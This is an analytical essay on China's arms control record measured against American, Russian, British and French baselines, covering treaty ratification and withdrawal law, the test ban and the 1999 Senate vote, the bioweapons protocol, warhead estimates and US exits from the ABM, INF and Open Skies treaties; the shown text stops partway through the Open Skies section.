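# Judging China's arms control record against American and Russian baselines

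## The treaties and the states being compared

Arms control treaties limit the weapons that a state may build, test, keep or use. China has joined some of these treaties, stayed outside others, and signed one without ratifying it. People who argue about that record tend to start from one of two claims, both true. One is that China has not ratified the treaty banning nuclear test explosions and will not disclose how many warheads it has. The other is that the United States has not ratified the test ban either and has withdrawn from several other treaties. How bad China looks depends on the baseline it is compared with, which could be an ideal state that signs every treaty and keeps to it, the United States, Russia, or a smaller nuclear power such as Britain or France.

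In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting nuclear tests, which both deny, and at the end of August 2026 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned the General Assembly that any new test could set off reciprocal ones (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). Gallagher (2019) collects several earlier American complaints about China in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*. In one, Frank Klotz, a senior nuclear official under President Obama, said China was not "the least bit interested" in formal talks on limiting its own nuclear weapons. Gallagher thinks such complaints go too far because, in her reading, China has long backed forms of arms control that most countries support but the United States will not accept.

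A deal to limit the most capable AI systems would be worth little without both the United States and China, and neither has a record of keeping or breaking such a deal. With little other evidence, people trying to predict whether Beijing would comply look at the closest commitments it has made before, which are usually on arms control.

### How a treaty binds a state, and how a state gets out

A state usually joins a treaty by signing it, which signals an intention to join, and later ratifying it, which makes the treaty legally binding on that state. Each country has its own procedure for ratification. An American president can ratify a treaty only after two thirds of the senators present consent (the test ban treaty failed to win that consent in 1999), while in China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides. A state that didn't sign before the signing period closed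 can accede, which has the same legal effect as signing and ratifying.

Official statements can obscure the difference between signing a treaty and ratifying it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs writes that China "has signed all international treaties" on non-proliferation and was among the first to sign the test ban. A reader who does not know the difference could conclude that the test ban fully binds China, which has not ratified it.

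Even ratification may not be enough, because the treaty itself has to enter into force, and each treaty sets its own condition for that. The condition in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) is unusually demanding, since the treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt*, 2026). Tonga's ratification in July 2026 brought the totals to 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* from the CTBTO, which runs the treaty's monitoring. Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing, those of China, the United States, Russia, Egypt, Iran, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea, so China's ratification alone would not bring the treaty into force.

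Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a state that has signed a treaty must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has ratified a treaty not yet in force has the same duty, provided that entry into force "is not unduly delayed". The test ban's object and purpose are simple enough that an ordinary nuclear test would plainly breach this duty. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, holds that the duty still covers Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023 but remains a signatory.

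Outside the plain cases the duty gets murky. The journal article *Legal character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention* describes it as relatively vague, since Article 18 does not define when a state breaches it and leaves the consequences of a breach just as unclear. A government can also free itself simply by announcing that it will not ratify. And Britain and France ratified the test ban in 1998, so a lawyer could argue that 28 years is an undue delay and that the duty has lapsed for exactly the two nuclear powers that did ratify and stuck to it. That would be an odd result, but the wording leaves room for it. (Two of the five states are not parties to the Vienna Convention in the first place. The United States signed it and never ratified, and France never signed, though American governments have long treated much of it as customary law.)

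Most arms control treaties contain a withdrawal clause, and a state that follows it does not violate the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) require three months' notice, and the test ban treaty requires six. Under all three, the state must decide that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it makes that judgement itself. A withdrawal can still leave a state's status in dispute. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993, "suspended" it one day before it would have taken effect, and then declared in January 2003 that it was leaving at once. SIPRI's *Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2023), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, still lists North Korea among the parties, with a note that the other parties dispute its status.

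A government that suspends a treaty remains a party but announces that it will not carry out some or all of its obligations for now. In 2023 Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. It stopped the data exchanges and consultations but said it would keep to the numerical limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). The US State Department called the suspension "legally invalid".

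A violation is different from either of these because the state remains a party while doing what the treaty forbids. The Soviet Union belonged to the BWC from the day it entered into force but ran a large biological weapons programme anyway, which a list of members could not have revealed.

Verification is the use of inspections, sensors and data exchanges to check whether parties are violating a treaty. Treaties differ widely in how much verification they provide. New START allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The test ban has a worldwide monitoring network, with 307 certified facilities in place, but nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force. The BWC has no inspectors, only a three-person support unit in Geneva that helps states carry out the treaty and circulates their annual reports. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons must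 accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept them only voluntarily, as China does for civilian facilities.

None of the treaties that China has joined requires it to publish a warhead count, so its silence isn't a violation, though it may be a fair ground for complaint. Gallagher reports a consensus among Chinese security specialists that verification is an integral part of a treaty, and adds that China may refuse a stand-alone "transparency" measure that it could accept inside a binding agreement. Chinese officials also put more weight on declared intentions, such as the promise never to use nuclear weapons first, than on the numbers and locations of weapons. This position is consistent, but it is also convenient for a state whose arsenal is growing.

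### Where the five states stand

The table below shows the status of the five states under eight treaties. The NPT and BWC entries come from SIPRI's lists, most of China's dates from the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, the test ban row from the Arms Control Association, and most of the information on the American-Russian treaties from the Congressional Research Service. Russia took over the Soviet Union's obligations, so its column covers both. "Never eligible" means the treaty had two sides and no provision for a third.

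| Treaty | What it limits | China | United States | Russia | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT (1968) | Spread of nuclear weapons beyond five states | Party (1992) | Party | Party | Party | Party (1992) |
| BWC (1972) | Bans making and keeping biological weapons | Party (1984) | Party | Party | Party | Party (1984) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, CWC (1993) | Bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons | Party (1997) | Party | Party | Party | Party |
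| CTBT (1996, not in force) | Bans all nuclear explosions | Signed only | Signed only | Signed; ratified 2000, revoked 2023 | Ratified 1998 | Ratified 1998 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, ABM (1972) | Limited defences against long-range missiles | Never eligible | Left 2002 | Party until the treaty ended in 2002 | Never eligible | Never eligible |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, INF (1987) | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Never eligible | Left 2019 | Suspended 2019; treaty ended that year | Never eligible | Never eligible |
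| New START (2010) | Capped deployed long-range warheads, missiles and bombers | Never eligible | Expired 2026 | Suspended 2023; expired 2026 | Never eligible | Never eligible |
| Open Skies (1992) | Obliges members to allow unarmed observation flights | Never a party | Left 2020 | Left 2021 | Party | Party |

China, the United States and Russia now have the same status under every treaty in the table. All three belong to the NPT, the BWC and the CWC. All three have signed the test ban, but none has a ratification in place. None participates in the other four treaties. The United States and Russia once participated in those four but stopped by withdrawing, suspending participation or letting the treaty expire, whereas China never joined any of them.

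China was never a party to any treaty in the table that capped nuclear forces. The INF Treaty abolished a class of missile, and New START held each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The ABM Treaty limited defences against such weapons. All three were bilateral treaties between Washington and Moscow. China did join the NPT, but that treaty does not cap the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear powers. It forbids them to pass nuclear weapons to anyone else and commits them to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. China has therefore had few limits of this kind to break or abandon, which affects how much credit it deserves for never having withdrawn from such a treaty.

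But describing China as "never eligible" is slightly too generous. In 2020 the first Trump administration sought to bring Beijing into its arms control talks with Moscow, and China declined. China also never applied to join the Open Skies Treaty, though the existing members could have admitted other states by consensus.

Any criticism of China for joining the BWC and the NPT late also applies to France, because both countries joined the BWC in 1984 and the NPT in 1992, many years after the treaties had opened for signature. A different selection of treaties would change the comparison somewhat. Neither China nor France has joined the 1963 Partial Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, though the other three states have. But SIPRI lists China as a party to the treaty against placing nuclear weapons on the seabed and to the convention against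 using environmental modification as a weapon, while France is in neither.

### How many warheads each state has

The five states' nuclear arsenals differ greatly in size. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that in January 2026 Russia had about 4,400 warheads in its military stockpile, the United States about 3,700, China 620, France 290 and Britain 225. These figures exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, of which Russia has roughly 1,020, the United States 1,342 and France up to 80. Including them gives the totals that newspapers often print, 5,420 for Russia and 5,042 for the United States, but the stockpile is the better figure for comparing what each state could use.

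Most of the public numbers come from the same few researchers. Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda write SIPRI's estimates and lead the team that produces the Federation of American Scientists' tables and the regular surveys in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, so agreement among those three sources is not independent confirmation. Official figures offer a partial check. The American estimate is well supported because the US government declassified a count of 3,748 warheads for September 2023 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*). For Russia, US Strategic Command gave a figure of approximately 4,600 in March 2026, the first time in more than three decades that the US government had disclosed such a number (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Kristensen and Korda think the true figure is probably closer to 4,400.

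The estimate for China's arsenal is much less certain. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, July 2026) puts it at approximately 600 warheads, 20 below the January estimate, but describes the arsenal as still growing. The difference reflects the method's imprecision, not Chinese policy.

By either count China has more warheads than Britain and France together and about a sixth of the American stockpile. Nearly all of its warheads are in storage, with perhaps 34 deployed. Even if China had deployed every warhead it owned in January 2026, it would have been far below New START's ceiling of 1,550. Its stockpile is also growing faster than any other country's. The US Department of Defense judged in 2024 that China may have over 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) notes that this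 would still be only about a quarter of the current Russian or American stockpile.

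## The test ban, the bioweapons protocol and the US Senate

China, the United States and Russia have all left the test ban treaty unratified, but each reached that position differently. The American process is the best documented because it ended in a public vote.

### The Senate vote of October 1999

President Clinton was the first world leader to sign the treaty, in September 1996, and he sent it to the Senate a year later. It stalled there for two years. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to take it up until the administration had sent him two unrelated sets of agreements, one of them the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators signed a letter asking for hearings, and in September one of them threatened to hold up the Senate's other business. The majority leader, Trent Lott, then surprised them by offering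 a vote almost at once. He could do so with little risk of the treaty passing, because Jon Kyl, a leading opponent, had counted 34 senators against it by mid-September, according to the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*, and 34 are enough to block any treaty. The Democrats accepted anyway, partly because they expected no other chance before 2001.

The Senate had 12 days to consider the test ban. It held three days of hearings, only one of them in the Foreign Relations Committee, whereas the INF Treaty had received 23 days of committee hearings and nine days on the floor. When the White House saw that the treaty would fail, it tried to postpone the vote, and 62 senators signed a letter supporting a delay. But changing the schedule required the agreement of all 100 senators, and a few conservatives who wanted to defeat the treaty refused, according to the Arms Control Association's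 *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*. The Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999) records the result on 13 October as 48 in favour and 51 against, with one senator answering "present". Four Republicans voted for the treaty, which fell 19 votes short of the 67 needed for ratification.

The opponents had two main arguments, and Richard Lugar made both. He had often supported arms control, and had fought for Senate approval of the INF Treaty, two treaties cutting long-range nuclear weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Lugar (1999), in *Statement by Senator Lugar (R-IN) in Opposition of the CTBT*, argued first that the United States could not reliably detect violations. It could miss explosions below a few kilotons, he wrote, and a country could muffle a bigger one by setting it off in a cavern. An on-site inspection would need 30 votes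 on the treaty's 51-member executive council, and the inspected state could then close off 50 square kilometres. The signatories also disagreed about what the treaty banned. By Lugar's account, Russia thought it allowed hydronuclear experiments, which release a very small amount of nuclear energy, and the United States thought it did not. The US secretary of defense and the country's top general conceded in testimony that some small tests might go unnoticed, but held that tests so small would have no military significance.

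The second argument was about ageing warheads. In a letter that one opponent read out in a *Senate Floor Speech*, six former secretaries of defense told the Senate's leaders that without testing, confidence in the arsenal "would inevitably decline". The government planned to replace testing with computer simulation and laboratory experiments, but this programme, called stockpile stewardship, would not be complete for about ten years. The directors of the three weapons laboratories did not help the treaty's cause when they testified that the country was entering "uncharted waters". A day later they wrote jointly that they were confident in the programme if Congress funded it fully, but by then most of the key senators had made up their minds.

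Supporters replied that engineers had rarely used nuclear tests to find faults and had instead taken warheads apart and inspected them. Of some 830 defects found in stockpiled weapons between 1958 and 1993, nuclear tests revealed fewer than 1 percent, according to a laboratory study that the Arms Control Association cites. The physicist Richard Garwin told the Senate that a part could be rebuilt to its original specification any number of times and still work as well as the original.

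Twenty-seven years later the stockpile argument looks a good deal weaker than the verification argument. The former secretaries made a prediction, and it has not come true so far: in August 2024 the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains American warheads, said there were "no technical reasons" to test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). Lugar's worry about small tests is still alive. The monitoring network works better than the treaty's negotiators expected, but a very low-yield explosion could still escape it, as Daryl Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association, acknowledged in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The Senate's vote made this gap harder to close. When Washington accused Beijing in 2026 of a tiny test in 2020, it had no inspection to ask for, because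 the treaty was still not in force. (Lugar could fairly answer that it might not have found 30 votes for one.)

It is hard to say how much of the vote was about any of this. Clinton called it "partisan politics of the worst kind", while Lott said the treaty was defeated because of its flaws. The Arms Control Association, which supported the treaty, also puts a large share of the blame on the White House, which never appointed anyone to build support in the Senate and spent the previous two years on NATO enlargement, impeachment and a war in Yugoslavia. Lugar, who opposed the treaty, complained of the same neglect.

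### Why no president has tried again

The Republicans who had voted against the treaty said within days that they still wanted the United States to refrain from testing, according to the International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999). Nearly everyone since has been comfortable with that position, because a moratorium gives a president most of what the treaty would give without requiring Senate votes.

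George W. Bush opposed the treaty but supported the moratorium. Barack Obama promised in Prague in April 2009 to pursue ratification immediately, according to Nikitin's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016), but he took New START to the Senate first and never put the test ban to a vote. The first Trump administration abandoned the goal of ratification. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) calls this a reversal of decades of American policy, which overlooks Bush's opposition to the treaty. Joe Biden favoured the treaty but began his term with a Senate split 50 to 50, and the second Trump administration has declared that it will not ask for the Senate's consent, according to Kimball's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025). A president who wanted the treaty would also have to consider that a second defeat would do more harm than not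 holding a vote.

Senate opposition only partly explains why the United States has not ratified the test ban treaty. It is a fair explanation for the Clinton years, and probably for the Obama and Biden years, but for about 14 of the 27 years since the Senate vote, the president did not want the treaty either.

The US moratorium has a weak legal basis. In 1992 Congress banned underground tests after September 1996 unless a foreign state tested after that date. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, which lifted the ban. Since then American restraint has rested on presidential policy and on the country's duty as a signatory of the treaty. In September 2016 the five recognised nuclear powers acknowledged in a joint statement that a test would breach that duty. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) treats the statement as expressing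 an existing legal obligation. Washington and Beijing have therefore both publicly accepted the obligation.

### China's missing ratification, and Russia's

China signed the test ban on the same day as the United States, 24 September 1996, two months after its last acknowledged test. By signing, it accepted a large disadvantage, which a government that cared only about catching up would not have done. Kulacki (2019), in *Don't Scapegoat China for Killing the INF Treaty*, counts 47 Chinese tests up to then against 1,067 American ones (the US government's own count is 1,054). Weapons designers use test data to check their computer models, so a ban at that point preserved the American lead.

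China, like the United States, has signed but not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The usual explanation is that Beijing is waiting for Washington, which is plausible because the two signed together and no Chinese leader would gain much by moving first. But China's public statements don't make its ratification conditional on American ratification. Around 2000, Chinese officials said that the government had sent the treaty to the National People's Congress for ratification. In November 2009, Obama and Hu Jintao issued a joint statement committing both governments to pursue ratification as soon as possible, with neither commitment depending on the other. *Holding the line* (2026), a July commentary in the state newspaper China Daily, credited China with supporting the treaty's entry into force and preparing at home to implement it, and praised 30 years of restraint.

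Britain and France ratified the test ban before the Senate voted, and Russia did so a few months afterwards. China could also have ratified without waiting for the United States, and it would have given up little, since it says it already refrains from testing. The party leadership faces no obstacle like the US Senate. The Standing Committee does not defy it on questions of this kind, so the leadership could secure ratification if it wanted to. China may well have held off because it is waiting for Washington, but that is its own choice, and one it mostly avoids stating. That motive is also hard to distinguish from a wish to keep the option of testing while its arsenal grows.

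On the test ban treaty, China's record is closer to that of the United States than either side's advocates like to admit. One American president publicly tried and failed to get the treaty ratified, and two have opposed it. China's leaders have never opposed it, but they have never tried to complete ratification either. A forecaster who wants to know whether a Chinese signature leads to ratification should count this treaty as a failure for both China and the United States.

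Russia's case is different because it revoked its ratification of the test ban treaty. In October 2023 President Putin said that Russia could mirror the American position, parliament passed the bill with no votes against, and he signed it in November. Russia says it will test only if the United States does. The revocation changed little in practice, because Russia gave up no inspections and is still bound by its signature.

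The stated reason is weak, though, because the imbalance was there from the start. The United States had already refused to ratify when Russia ratified in 2000. The difference by 2023 was the war in Ukraine, and the obvious interpretation is that Moscow wanted to frighten Western governments. The European Union proposed that the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty "strongly regret" the decision. According to a briefing from a Vienna research centre (VCDNP, 2026), the non-aligned states have been reluctant to criticise Russia for it and would probably be just as unwilling to criticise China based on American claims.

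### President Trump's announcement on testing

At the end of October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant, because that department tests missiles while the Department of Energy works on warheads, as Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*. They found that later remarks by the vice president and the secretary of defense did not clarify this. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, gave the clearest explanation, telling Fox News that the plan was for "systems tests" of a weapon's other parts and that "these are not nuclear explosions", as Defense Daily reported in *Trump: China, Russia Are Testing*. Such tests would not have been new, because the United States had already carried out 34 subcritical experiments since 1992. These use nuclear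 material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, and neither the treaty nor the moratorium forbids them.

Other signals pointed towards real explosions. On 31 October the United States cast the only vote against an annual UN resolution supporting the test ban and the global moratorium, the first time it had opposed the resolution, according to the Arms Control Association. In February 2026 a senior NNSA official sent his staff a memo telling them to carry out the president's directive on testing, but it listed the activities as "TBD", according to *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (Liang, 2026). The agency's budget request that spring was its largest ever but had no line for nuclear testing, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities* (2026). Members of Congress asked officials about testing policy at hearings in April and May, according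 to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). In May, *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2026), by Schneider, a former Pentagon official, still described the announcement as an order to resume.

By October 2026 the United States had not resumed nuclear explosive testing. The National Nuclear Security Administration set off a blast under the Nevada desert on 30 September, but it used chemical explosives and was meant to improve detection of other countries' low-yield tests, according to NNSA (2026). A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the administration was pressing Beijing for mutual visits to nuclear sites. If these included the two countries' test sites, they could provide some of the verification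 that the test ban treaty cannot provide while it is not in force.

The official goal is to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential decision. A 2012 study by the National Academies of Sciences found that safety and environmental rules take up more of that time than the engineering does. The president could waive those rules by declaring an emergency. One argument for testing, held in 2020 by some advocates inside and outside the first Trump administration, is that it would help bring Russia and China into talks. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, replies that a restart would help China and Russia more than the United States, because they have less test data and weaker computing and would use new tests to catch up. Judging by the figures above, he seems right, at least about China. Putin has said that Russia would respond in kind.

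The announcement matters for judging reliability because it faced so few obstacles. No American law prevented it, and the president did not have to leave a treaty or notify anyone before putting a 33-year-old policy in doubt with one post. China's moratorium is no harder to reverse, and people outside its leadership might not hear about the decision in advance.

### The draft bioweapons protocol

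The other American refusal that critics bring up most often, that of the bioweapons protocol, did not involve the Senate. In 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to give the treaty the inspections it lacks. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had condensed the competing drafts into a single text of about 200 pages. Under it, each state would have declared its most relevant laboratories and factories every year. A new organisation would have visited some of them at random, and a state that suspected another of cheating could have requested an investigation.

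On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the protocol and that redrafting would not fix it. He argued that it would not catch cheats, because a plant that makes vaccines can use much of the same equipment to grow a weapon, and visitors to a site that was breaking the rules might see nothing wrong. He also said that visits would put at risk the secrets of American drug companies and of the government's own biodefence work. Finally, he feared that the protocol would weaken the export controls that the Australia Group, a group of supplier countries, applies to dangerous microbes and equipment.

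The objection about detection was serious, and many people outside the Bush administration shared it. Amy Smithson of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, had gathered experts from industry and research laboratories who doubted that the proposed visits would work, and she published their criticisms that May as *House of Cards*. China, Iran, Pakistan and a few others disliked the chairman's text for other reasons, and had insisted that spring on going back to the older draft. Several of them wanted looser export controls, which Washington feared. Russia wanted definitions and quantity thresholds that Western governments thought would open loopholes. The European Union's members also saw weaknesses but wanted to finish the protocol. But only the United States rejected it outright, and in December 2001 it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate.

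The American concern for secrecy soon looked more suspicious. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had run secret biodefence projects, one of which built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Whether that work broke the convention is disputed, but inspectors would have had questions about it.

 

Refusing a draft does not by itself count against a state's reliability. The United States broke no promise by rejecting the protocol, and it stayed a party to the convention. A government that turns down a text it thinks unworkable may even take its commitments more seriously than one that signs and then ignores them. The refusal is better evidence of how much inspection a state will accept on its own soil. The American position on inspection was awkward. Two years earlier, senators had rejected the test ban partly because they thought its inspections were too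 weak, and now the administration was rejecting a protocol partly because it thought visiting inspectors would see too much. Both complaints can be true, but American officials rarely accept the second one when China makes it.

### What the two-thirds rule does to American promises

No party has held 67 Senate seats since the 1960s, so every treaty needs votes from the president's opponents, who can demand concessions in return. To win Republican votes for New START, Obama committed about $85 billion over ten years to the nuclear weapons complex, and the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010. Kulacki puts the figure at more than a trillion dollars, but that is closer to later estimates of what replacing the whole arsenal would cost over three decades, and much of that spending would have happened without the treaty. Either way, Chinese officials could see that an agreement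 to limit nuclear weapons came with a promise to spend more on them.

The Senate also tried to stop later presidents from going around it. In its 2010 resolution approving New START, it declared that further arms reduction agreements may be made only as treaties. But the Congressional Research Service notes that a president can still make nonbinding political commitments without asking the Senate. Outside arms control, well over nine in ten American agreements concluded since the Second World War are executive agreements, which bind the country under international law without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires.

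A US president can withdraw unilaterally from an agreement that a predecessor made without the Senate. In March 2015, while Obama was negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that his successor could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen". Obama concluded the deal as a political commitment that July, and Trump left it in 2018.

Some scholars argue that the difficulty of ratification makes a treaty more credible. A president who works for months and trades favours to win 67 votes shows that he means it, and the vote shows that part of the opposition agrees, so the promise should outlast his presidency. Lisa Martin argued along these lines in *Democratic Commitments* (2000). Julian Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019) tested a version of the idea on American agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012, and found that treaties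 stayed in force longer than agreements that Congress had approved by ordinary majorities. But presidents choose which form to use, and if they save treaties for the deals they already expect to last, those deals might have lasted as long without the Senate's consent. Also, few of the agreements in such a sample limit major weapons.

The opposing view is that a promise has no credibility if nobody can obtain it. Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz argue in *The Ratification Premium* (2018) that presidents with a reputation as doves have to concede more than hawks to get an arms control agreement approved, often by agreeing to new weapons spending. Judith Kelley and Jon Pevehouse argue in *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (2015) that many treaties stall without a vote because they must compete for Senate time and presidential effort. That explanation fits the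 test ban between 1997 and 1999 quite well.

The two views are compatible, since the first concerns promises the Senate has already approved and the second concerns how many win approval. For arms control, getting approval seems the larger problem. The test ban has waited in the Senate since 1997, while the testing moratorium, which was never ratified, has held under every president since 1992. Senate consent also protects a treaty less than the first view suggests, because in practice a president can withdraw without asking the Senate again.

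## American withdrawals from treaties

American presidents can leave treaties without a Senate vote, and they have left three arms control treaties this way since 2001. George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and Donald Trump left the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. Each time, the government publicly announced that it was leaving and gave the notice the treaty required. Critics usually add two more cases, the 2018 exit from the nuclear deal with Iran and the 2026 refusal to keep observing New START's limits after it expired. Neither was a withdrawal from a treaty, but the exit from the Iran deal is the hardest of the five to defend.

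### What a withdrawal clause requires

The ABM Treaty (1972) had no end date, but Article XV let either side leave on the same "supreme interests" grounds as the NPT and the test ban. The departing side had to give six months' notice and state the extraordinary events behind its decision. The INF Treaty contains a nearly identical clause (Reagan Library, 1987).

The other side has no right to reject the reasons given, but it gets six months to negotiate or adjust its own forces, and a written explanation that anyone can later compare with what happened. The Open Skies Treaty also requires six months' notice, but a departing member does not have to give reasons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article XIII*, an article-by-article analysis. Canada and Hungary, which administer the treaty, must then call a conference of the members within 60 days.

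Even a lawful exit tells a state's partners something about how long its commitments last.

### The ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. The theory was that if neither side had such a defense, neither would need to keep building more missiles to overcome the other's defenses. A 1974 amendment limited each side to one site with up to 100 interceptors.

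President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. In the notice, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints, Bush justified the decision on the grounds that states and other groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction and that several states were developing long-range missiles. He described Russia as a partner and the treaty as a relic of past hostility, and he did not accuse Russia of breaking it.

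The attacks of September 11 gave Bush his best argument for leaving the ABM Treaty, but the idea was older. John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, recalled in Interfax's *U.S. National Security Advisor John Bolton* (2018) that he had been due to fly to Moscow on the day of the attacks and first discussed withdrawal with the Russians later that week. In a mild reply, which his UN ambassador circulated in *Letter dated 13 December 2001* (Lavrov, 2001), President Putin called the decision mistaken but said it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia had long been able to get past missile defences. He also revealed that Washington had repeatedly proposed that the two countries leave together and that he had refused.

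Arms control between the United States and Russia continued for a while. In May 2002, before the American exit from the ABM Treaty took effect, Bush and Putin signed a treaty cutting each side's deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. But the day after the exit took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles carrying several warheads each but had never entered into force. Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000) records that when the Russian parliament approved START II in April 2000, it wrote into the law that an American exit from the ABM Treaty would entitle Russia to withdraw.

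### The INF Treaty and its two reasons

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned. Russia denied the accusation. Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. The administration planned to give notice in early December but waited 60 days because Angela Merkel and other European leaders wanted more time to press Moscow, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019). The United States gave notice on 2 February 2019, stopped observing the treaty immediately, and left on 2 August. The treaty had no clause on suspension, but general treaty law lets a state suspend a bilateral treaty if the other party has seriously breached it.

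Trump and his officials gave two reasons, which lead to different conclusions about American reliability. The first was the Russian missile. That August, the National Institute for Public Policy (2018), an American think tank, had argued for giving notice because Russia's violations were continuing, and warned that tolerating them would erode the credibility of arms control. NATO backed the decision. Kimball (2019), in *Statement from Daryl G. Kimball, executive director*, pointed out that leaving would not remove any Russian missiles, but five years of complaints inside the treaty had not removed any either.

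The second reason was China, which had never been a party and had deployed large numbers of missiles in the banned range. Bolton estimated that between a third and a half of China's ballistic missiles would have broken the treaty if China had belonged to it. He said Washington had explored bringing other countries in from 2004 onwards, without success. A Russian analyst, Andrey Baklitskiy, wrote that the treaty had worked as "a security guarantee for China", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China lashes out at U.S. withdrawal from open skies treaty*. Sceptics replied that the United States could put its missiles on ships and aircraft, which the treaty never limited, and that it had few places in Asia to base them on land. Supporters answered that mobile launchers on land would be cheaper and harder to destroy, and that the navy was already overstretched.

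Officially, the United States left the INF Treaty because of Russia alone. On the day of the exit, Esper (2019), in *Statement From Secretary of Defense Mark T. Esper on the INF Treaty*, called the withdrawal "a direct result" of Russian violations. But the same day he talked about the long distances that new missiles would have to cover in the Pacific, according to Bugos (2019), in *U.S. Completes INF Treaty Withdrawal*. The Pentagon tested a missile of the formerly banned range 16 days after the exit. Earlier, when a reporter asked Bolton whether the United States would leave even if Russia came back into compliance, he avoided the question and asked how anyone could persuade Russia to resume obligations it denied breaking.

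In January 2019, Russia offered to put the 9M729 on display if the United States showed that its missile defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. Washington refused, reasonably enough, because looking at a missile does not reveal how far it can fly, and insisted that Russia destroy the missiles.

Russia's violation of the INF Treaty was enough to justify leaving it, but concern about China's missiles probably explains why Washington did not look harder for a way to stay. Writing from the Carnegie Endowment's centre in Beijing, Zhao (2018) thought in *Why China Is Worried About the End of the INF Treaty* that this concern was widespread in Washington and much older than the Trump administration. The US Army's later deployments of Typhon, a ground launcher that the treaty would have banned, to the Philippines and Japan support his view.

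### Open Skies

The 34 members of the Open Skies Treaty made more than 1,500 flights over one another's territory in unarmed aircraft with agreed sensors, according to Davis in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the American exit on 21 May 2020, and it took effect on 22 November. He accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania. He also accused it of closing a 10-kilometre strip along its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia and of refusing a flight over a military exercise in 2019.

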